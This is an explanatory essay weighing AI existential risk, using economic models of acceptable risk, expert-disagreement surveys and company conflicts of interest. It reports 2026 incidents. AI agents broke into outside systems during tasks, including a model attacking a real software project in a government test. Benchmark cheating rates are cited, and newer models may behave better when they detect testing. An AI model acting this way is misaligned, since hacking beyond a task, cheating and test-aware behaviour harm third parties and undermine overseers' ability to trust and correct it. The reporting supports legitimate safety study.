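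These limits make an endless intelligence explosion less likely, but the danger doesn't require one. Before any bottleneck stopped progress, three or four new generations of AI could arrive too quickly for safety testing to keep up.

### Dangers that need no misaligned AI

Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI does what its users want. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that deliberate misuse can begin with a system working as intended, so better alignment with the user's goals would not prevent it.

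Well-aligned AI could also help a dictator. Rulers today depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and replacing them with obedient machines would remove that check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers, along with cyberattacks and new biological weapons. They work at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares and think humanity could probably survive all of these. But a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

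People could also lose their influence gradually, without a disaster or a malicious actor. A company might let AI handle its purchasing, and a ministry might let it decide who receives benefits. Each decision saves money, but it becomes harder to reverse as the staff who knew how to do the work leave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to prevent this by making the control of AI a large part of their work. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule a system and the ability to replace it. Their disempowerment would be permanent only if they also lost every realistic way of taking the decisions back, and widespread delegation isn't evidence that they would.

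### What the events of 2026 add

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents in the summer of 2026. Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic made a similar one about its own models (Fortune, 2026). In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a July test with some safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted.

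A sceptic would point out that these were failures of testing, that people discovered them, and that the damage was far below the trillion dollars in premise 4. LeCun said the agents did what their developers had asked, in badly designed sandboxes. A believer would see that explanation as part of the problem, because if the agents broke into other systems to help with an assigned task, they did what instrumental convergence predicts without being given a hostile goal. However, breaking into a computer to finish a task is very different from trying to gain lasting power over people.

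The British case also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks. Yet the model often said such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked about it separately. A model's moral judgments in conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of what it does during a task.

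Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) compares AI agents across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A sceptic can conclude that cheating is an engineering problem that some developers have nearly solved. A believer can reply that 0.8% still means 8,000 cases in a million tasks, and that companies release models with far higher rates. These differences matter for premise 3, which compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build an unsafe one that someone will still deploy.

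The incidents should probably change a person's estimate only moderately. Suppose someone agrees with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, and thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if the premise is right about how hard alignment is and a 60% chance if it's wrong. She should then raise her probability for premise 3 from 40% to 50%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Someone who thought such incidents very unlikely if alignment is easy would raise her estimate much more.

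Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's scenario, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. The drop in attacks could mean that Anthropic's training has improved or that the models behave better when they detect a test, and the difference is crucial for premise 3.

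## How large a risk the benefits could justify

Even if safety tests could establish exactly how dangerous an AI system is, people might still disagree about whether to go ahead with it. Two experts might agree that each year of running advanced AI would raise everyone's consumption by 10% and bring a 1% chance of human extinction, yet one might want to run it for 40 years and the other for less than five. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) derived both answers from one model by changing only how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer.

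### When to stop

In this model, a society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year the AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a chance d that everyone dies. If humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption forever.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g but has a probability d of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth v years of consumption, the expected loss is d × v. The gain and the loss both apply to every later year and every person, so the length of the future and the size of the population cancel out. Society should continue while d × v is smaller than g, and stop when the two are equal, which happens at v = g/d.

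Jones estimates that v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, is about 6 for Americans today. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year (g) and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction (d), another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6%. Society should therefore start using AI, and stop when v reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

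The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, a 10% raise does as much for a rich person as for a poor one. Counting today's consumption as 1, v is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% a year, compounded continuously. At a 1% annual risk, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%, so this society accepts a one in three chance of extinction.

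If the coefficient is 2, a 10% raise adds half as much to the well-being of someone who is twice as rich. Then v is 7 times consumption, minus 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%, which takes 4.5 years and brings a total extinction risk of about 4%.

The answers are so far apart because a coefficient of 2 sets an upper limit on well-being. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, infinite wealth would only reach 7. Risking the 6 to gain 1 more would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing were below one in seven. In a fuller version of the model, where people would get 2% richer each year without AI anyway, the maximum acceptable risk falls to 7%. Logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1, has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing,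 and much of the economics literature uses coefficients above 1.

The result is also very sensitive to the risk. If d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones describes his two values for d as "completely made up", and the surveys and forecasts are too imprecise to distinguish 1% a year from 2%.

### When AI also lengthens lives

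The fuller version replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk of extinction worth taking in two cases. In the first, the AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In the second, it also halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI at 1% annual risk | Total extinction risk | Largest single risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves the death rate |
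|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference to how much risk is justified because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. A person who is already rich gains little from more money, but another century of life is worth about as much to her as the century she might lose.

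The forecasting panel's median forecasts were that rapid progress would add ten years to American lives and bring growth of 5% a year in rich countries. Under Jones's formula, these benefits would justify an extra extinction risk of up to about 9% if the coefficient is 2, but only up to 7% if it is 3. The panel's forecasts imply an extra risk of about 8%, so two people who accept them all could still disagree about whether to go ahead. The calculation is rough because it treats benefits expected in 2050 and 2100 as immediate, which favours going ahead, but also treats a catastrophe that might kill a tenth of humanity as if it killed everyone.

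Society can also try to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing it would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the earlier model to include pauses. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, his results showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

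### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped bring the dangers of superintelligence to wide attention, considers how long to pause in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure ageing and most diseases.

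Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, people would have 1,400 × (1 − x) years left on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If a successful launch raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

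This only compares launching now with never launching, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18%, which raises everyone's chance of surviving the launch by two percentage points. But in his model 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch and gained the long life. The two effects almost cancel out, and the best delay is about eight months. If the risk started at 50%, the best delay would be about nine years. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to almost 19%.

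These delays are short partly because the model's death rate is too high. Bostrom turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, based on 170,000 deaths a day. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than he assumes. Using 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for an aging population.

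In other versions of the model, the best delay is usually longer if people care less about the distant future or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Expecting life to be much better after superintelligence shortens it. Bostrom also thinks that safety research would go fastest just after developers had built a sufficiently capable system, because they could test the system itself. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into less cooperative countries or become a permanent ban, and he doesn't recommend any particular policy.

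People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine or more limited AI slowed ageing, fewer people would die while superintelligence was delayed. Bostrom agrees and models a few such cases, but a reader of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that he never estimates how likely they are.

### Consent

A gamble that is good for the average person can be bad for many individuals. An 85-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy 25-year-old could wait twenty years for a safer one. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier date, and Jones finds that poor people have more reason than rich ones to gamble on growth. In Bostrom's analogy, only the patient who chooses the operation can die from it, but an AI launch would expose everyone to the risk, including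 people like the 25-year-old who would do better to wait.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that AI companies have not asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept the risk. He contrasts the companies with an imagined taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge but asks his passengers first. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

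Häggström accepts that individual consent can't be required, because giving everyone a veto would block almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he suggests requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but if he is right, a calculation based on life expectancy is a poor guide to what people want.

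Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointing out that someone can work out a patient's odds without taking the decision away from her. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. Another reader argued that a government that blocks a cure harms the people who then die of the disease. Those patients haven't consented to a delay either, so the lack of consent counts against both going ahead and delaying. A vote would be fairer than leaving the choice to a few companies, though the losing side would still bear a risk, or go without a cure, against its will.

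Voters would also need to know how many separate risks they were approving. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. As Häggström points out, a company can't treat this as the limit for each new model, because the risks add up. After 35 releases, each with a 2% chance of causing extinction, extinction would be more likely than survival.

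### Future generations

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested Bostrom's 97% limit with a deal in which 97% of people die for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in the original gamble, but most people would find the deal monstrous. The original gamble may be even worse, because the deal leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise and had never called a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance. Jones acknowledges a similar weakness in his model, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

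Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, but Bostrom deliberately leaves these people out. When he counted them in 2003, he calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The best delay by his calculations therefore ranges from months to millions of years, depending on whose lives he counts.

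Delay does little harm to future generations because, unlike extinction, it only postpones the benefits. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, waiting fifty years would use up 0.005% of that time, while a 1% risk of extinction would reduce it by 1% on average. But someone who dies in the tenth year of a delay never gets the benefits. Anyone choosing how long to wait has to decide how much that person's loss counts against the lives of people who don't exist yet.

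If unborn people count as much as people alive today, they outweigh every other consideration. A one in a million risk of killing all eight billion people alive means an average of 8,000 lives lost. Häggström cites an estimate of 10 million billion possible future people, which raises that average to 10 billion. Taking such calculations literally would mean giving up almost any activity with a tiny chance of ending humanity. Häggström now considers them an impractical detour, because people alive today already have enough reason to object to being killed.

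Jones found that giving the future more weight can lower or raise the largest acceptable risk. With a coefficient of 2, it lowers the limit from 7% to 3% if AI brings infinite wealth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this increase assumes that society must take the AI now or never have it. If a safer version could bring the same long lives fifty years later, concern for future generations would again be a reason to wait.

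People can give future generations some weight without counting them equally. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal delay grew from eight months to eleven years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. People could still expect to live another thousand years.

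## What the disagreement turns on

Differences in values explain part of the dispute over AI, but most optimists and pessimists already disagree about the odds of a catastrophe. Researchers have tested two possible explanations for this gap, and neither seems to account for much of it. One is that optimists haven't heard the arguments for concern, and the other is that the two sides expect different things from AI in the next few years.

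### Tools and agents

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that tend to go together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and the 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls the first view AI as a "controllable tool" and the second AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

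The two clusters overlap. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and that researchers should work on it.

Safety researchers and academics hardly differed on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, with average ratings of 3.7 and 3.4. They differed far more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (1.3 and 2.9) and on whether AGI is too far away to worry about (1.9 and 3.2). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. At most ten safety researchers took part, so only the larger differences mean much. These suggest the main dispute is over whether people could stop a misbehaving AI and how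 soon they might need to. LeCun, for example, expects machines that plan towards objectives and surpass humans, but expects engineers to stay in control.

### Does ignorance explain the calm?

Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. He writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew these ideas least were the least worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

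The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People can also hold the idea without knowing the term, since 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge.

Causation could also run the other way, with worried people seeking out the literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship that supported Field's study. They probably applied because they were already worried, and they need the vocabulary for their work.

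This could explain part of Field's most striking comparison, which concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of respondents who knew this idea thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the idea, so the 15% is about four people. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those eight agreed, the figure for the other 18 would be 22%. That is still well below 41%, but two more people agreeing would raise it to 33%.

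Field ran an experiment that tests the ignorance explanation more directly. He randomly gave each respondent one of four readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. But each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people completed this part, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

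### Eighty hours of argument

Much longer exposure to the arguments had almost as little effect. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The worried group were safety researchers and other specialists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

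The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions where they could question experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4.

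The definition of catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said this included only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected, because an AI that seized power might leave many people alive. But the definition can't explain most of the gap, because the medians were still 1% and 32% when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years.

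The sceptics could summarise most of their opponents' arguments well, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their calm. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already been through one long debate without changing their minds. A typical machine-learning researcher who had never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade.

This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations were asked whether anyone's beliefs had changed, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

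### How much the next few years could settle

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 events, nearly all of them by 2030, that might change people's minds. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened.

The question expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one sceptic, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and one worried participant, who put it at 22.9%. A yes would move them further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%, while a no would lower the worried participant's estimate to 19.4%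 and hardly change the sceptic's. Between them they gave a yes about a 22% chance, so on average the answer would narrow their gap of nearly 23 points by only about one point, or 5%.

Several popular topics had less effect on participants' estimates. The typical participant in either group would not have changed her estimate on learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% a year until 2030, or that the government had made testing compulsory before AI systems were deployed. On a longer-term question, each group was divided over what the evidence would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would mean that dangerous AI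 was close.

### This century or the next thousand years

Both groups thought very capable AI was very likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed sharply about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

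The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| When a bad outcome would first happen | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The groups' forecasts over a thousand years are close, but the worried group expects most of the danger this century and the sceptics expect most of it later. Forecasts for the year 3023 are worth very little as predictions, and many participants said people should be humble about long-range forecasts. But the forecasts do show that these sceptics aren't especially optimistic about AI in the long run.

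The sceptics expected the transition to be slow because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and organisations would take time to adopt new systems. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the worried group gave 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about slow adoption. If the sceptics are right, people will have generations to correct their mistakes, so much of the disagreement about danger comes from different expectations about how fast the transition will be.

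### Companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what could make progress much faster. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, mostly because it would speed up every other danger. The team invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations, so this 80% share may not hold across the field.

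Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected a longer wait because they foresaw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Nearly everyone accepted that AI can help with AI research, but they disagreed about whether the gains would compound. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and many expected good ideas to be harder for AI, partly because nobody can check in advance which ones will matter.

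Neither the academics' doubts about speed nor the company researchers' confidence shows whether they are optimistic about the results. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) treats belief in self-improvement as independent of hope about its results. Someone who expects self-improvement soon may look forward to cures or dread a loss of control.

Interviewees attributed the split partly to company researchers having watched their own models overcome one supposed limit after another. They also said that people who believe in the technology leave universities to work on it, and that companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate. One PhD student described pressure on academics too, saying that those who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

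If experience explains much of the split, academics should move towards the companies' view as they use stronger models themselves. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives some evidence that this has happened. He recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where the academics were easy to tell apart from the futurists. The academics avoided speculation because overpromising had damaged the field's reputation during earlier slumps known as AI winters. In November 2026 he wrote that academics are still a bit more cautious, but that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that they are confident AI will remain unable to do for long. As an ordinary user, he had asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt, though the resulting model was poor.

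This is one academic's impression, but it fits the events of the year. Yet people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about what would happen next. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's software, while others pictured AI that runs its own factories, or AI whose reasoning no human could follow. Better cybersecurity might reassure someone picturing stronger software, but it would do little to reassure someone who expects not to understand anything the AI is doing.

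### Who has to prove what

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. The worried group replied, as Soares does, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Each side put the burden of proof on the other. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics listed the worried group's best arguments, they left out the argument that many things would have to go right. The sceptics may therefore have understood their opponents less well than the organisers thought.

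A burden of proof works like a starting probability. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and another with 20%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 1% and the second to 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

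The sceptics started with a low estimate of the risk because, they observed, the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the many species, such as large mammals on most continents, that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither precedent fits AI well, because earlier technologies couldn't do research and the extinct mammals didn't design humans.

Readers of the summary argued about which side has the burden of proof. One suggested that the worried side needs long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with all of history. A superforecaster agreed, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade careful people who had no obvious reason to be biased. Another reader objected that the organisers had picked those people because they were sceptical. The superforecaster's point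 is a good reason to distrust any detailed story of how AI takes over. It counts less against the simple argument that creating agents more powerful than ourselves is dangerous, which he said he found more persuasive than anything complicated.

A person's starting point may also reflect a general outlook that has little to do with AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasters' answers about AI with their answers about a catastrophe with no obvious connection to AI. The third of forecasters most worried about AI gave this catastrophe a 0.14% chance by 2100, while the least worried third gave it 0.01%. This pattern can't show whether the worried forecasters are too gloomy or the others too complacent.

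The burden of proof may matter less for policy than for forecasting. One of the sceptics wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

### What would change their minds

Three of the events that participants considered in 2023 can now be compared with what has happened since. Each cell of the table shows the group's median risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens by 2030, followed by the median if it doesn't.

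| Event | Sceptics | Worried group | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% | Happened |
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 23% | Some warning signs |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2% / 24% | Not happened |

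The sceptics had given AI a 20% chance of producing a major mathematical proof, while the worried group had given it 10%. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but both groups had said in advance that such a success would barely change their estimates of the risk.

Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis may matter more to people who doubted that AI could soon automate research. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be a key milestone. The proof is several times that long, but the professor was thinking of rewriting PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, where no automatic check can guarantee that every line does what its users need.

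The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger rather than theory, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to one. The break-in doesn't show that a model can copy itself or survive attempts to shut it down. It comes closer to another of the 2023 questions, about whether developers would disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics gave that a 5% chance and said that, if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 0.2%.

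A convincing theoretical solution to alignment would lower the worried group's estimate the most, from 25% to 2%. Some researchers now hope that AI can do the alignment research, but Conitzer's impression in November 2026 was that even the people most enthusiastic about this don't feel ready for recursive self-improvement.

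## How commercial interests can shape expert opinion

Long debates hardly changed the minds of sceptics or worried experts, and how well they know the literature explains little of their disagreement. Money might explain more, because many people who forecast AI's future work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope for a job at one, and the sums involved have become very large.

A person has a conflict of interest when something such as money or career could distort a judgment that other people rely on. The term describes circumstances, so a person can have a conflict without doing anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company has one when that company comes before her court, even if she would rule the same way without them. A person with a conflict may also be sincere, though sincere people can still be wrong. A chief scientist with a billion dollars in shares may honestly believe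 that her company's models are safe, and be right, while a professor with no shares may be wrong. Someone's interest doesn't refute their claim, but it is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word.

### Who joins and who leaves

A company can end up with a staff who mostly share one opinion without changing anyone's mind, if people who already hold that opinion are more likely to join. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 researchers expect AI to transform the world soon. If half of those 200 take jobs at frontier companies, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the companies employ 140 of the researchers. Of those 140, 71% hold this view, compared with 12% of the 860 who stay outside.

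This kind of selection can favour either reassurance or alarm. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, because the founders had left OpenAI mainly over safety. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep that culture while growing to more than 5,000 people. Employees who come to think the work is reckless have a reason to leave, so resignations tend to make the remaining staff less worried on average and add to the number of worried former employees who speak in public.

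### Shares

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 set a public price for its employees' shares. According to company filings cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the offer price of $83, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion. That is an average of roughly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees, consistent with the figure of over $40 million in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). The typical employee has much less, because early staff own so much. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, so the median is probably around $10 million or lower.

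Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A $1 rise in the share price adds about $240 million to each founder's wealth. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their personal financial motive, but a donor who wants to pay for malaria treatment also has a reason to want a high share price.

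An employee can easily lose more from a fall in her shares than a lower risk to her own life is worth to her. Suppose a pause would cut the value of her $10 million stake by a fifth and lower everyone's risk of dying by one percentage point. She would lose $2 million. If she values her life at $10 million, as Jones assumed for a typical American, the lower risk is worth $100,000 to her. If she values her life at $50 million because she is wealthy, it is still worth only $500,000. The benefit to everyone else is vastly greater, and she may care a great deal about them, but owning shares gives her no extra reason to care.

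Owning a stake in an AI company pushes people to believe that AI will be powerful, profitable and safe enough to sell, so it mostly encourages them to worry less about danger. But companies also have a legal reason to disclose risks in a prospectus, the document they show to investors, because investors can sue over risks it omits. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it still plays down the danger a good deal to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

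Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of its share price on its board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" that generally elects most of the directors. But the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. They and the employees have the most at stake financially, and Mowshowitz points out that together they can overrule the trust.

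Some of the gains from an AI company's success go to its rivals. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amazon and Google among the investors who profited, so a Google researcher who owns Google shares benefits a little when Anthropic does well.

### Funding, access and silence

University researchers depend on companies too. Nur Ahmed and two colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, compared with 11% in 2010. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which covers a broader group of notable models, attributes nearly 90% of those from 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Universities still publish much of the most cited research, but a student who wants to work on the most capable models now usually has to join a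 company.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's opinion. Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask, which is harder to detect than a biased answer. A professor who relies on a company's computing credits can still publish a critical result, but she may prefer projects the company will find useful. Most of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Overall, company funding probably makes experts more reassuring about the funder's products.

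Access to unreleased models can make experts sound more pessimistic or more optimistic. An outside tester who sees a dangerous new ability early may become more alarmed than her colleagues, but she may also soften her report so that the company invites her back. The terms of access can also hide an expert's relationship with a company. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the mathematics test that forecasters used to measure AI progress, and its contract stopped Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. The test may still be good, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems didn't know who was paying, so they couldn't consider this when deciding whether to help.

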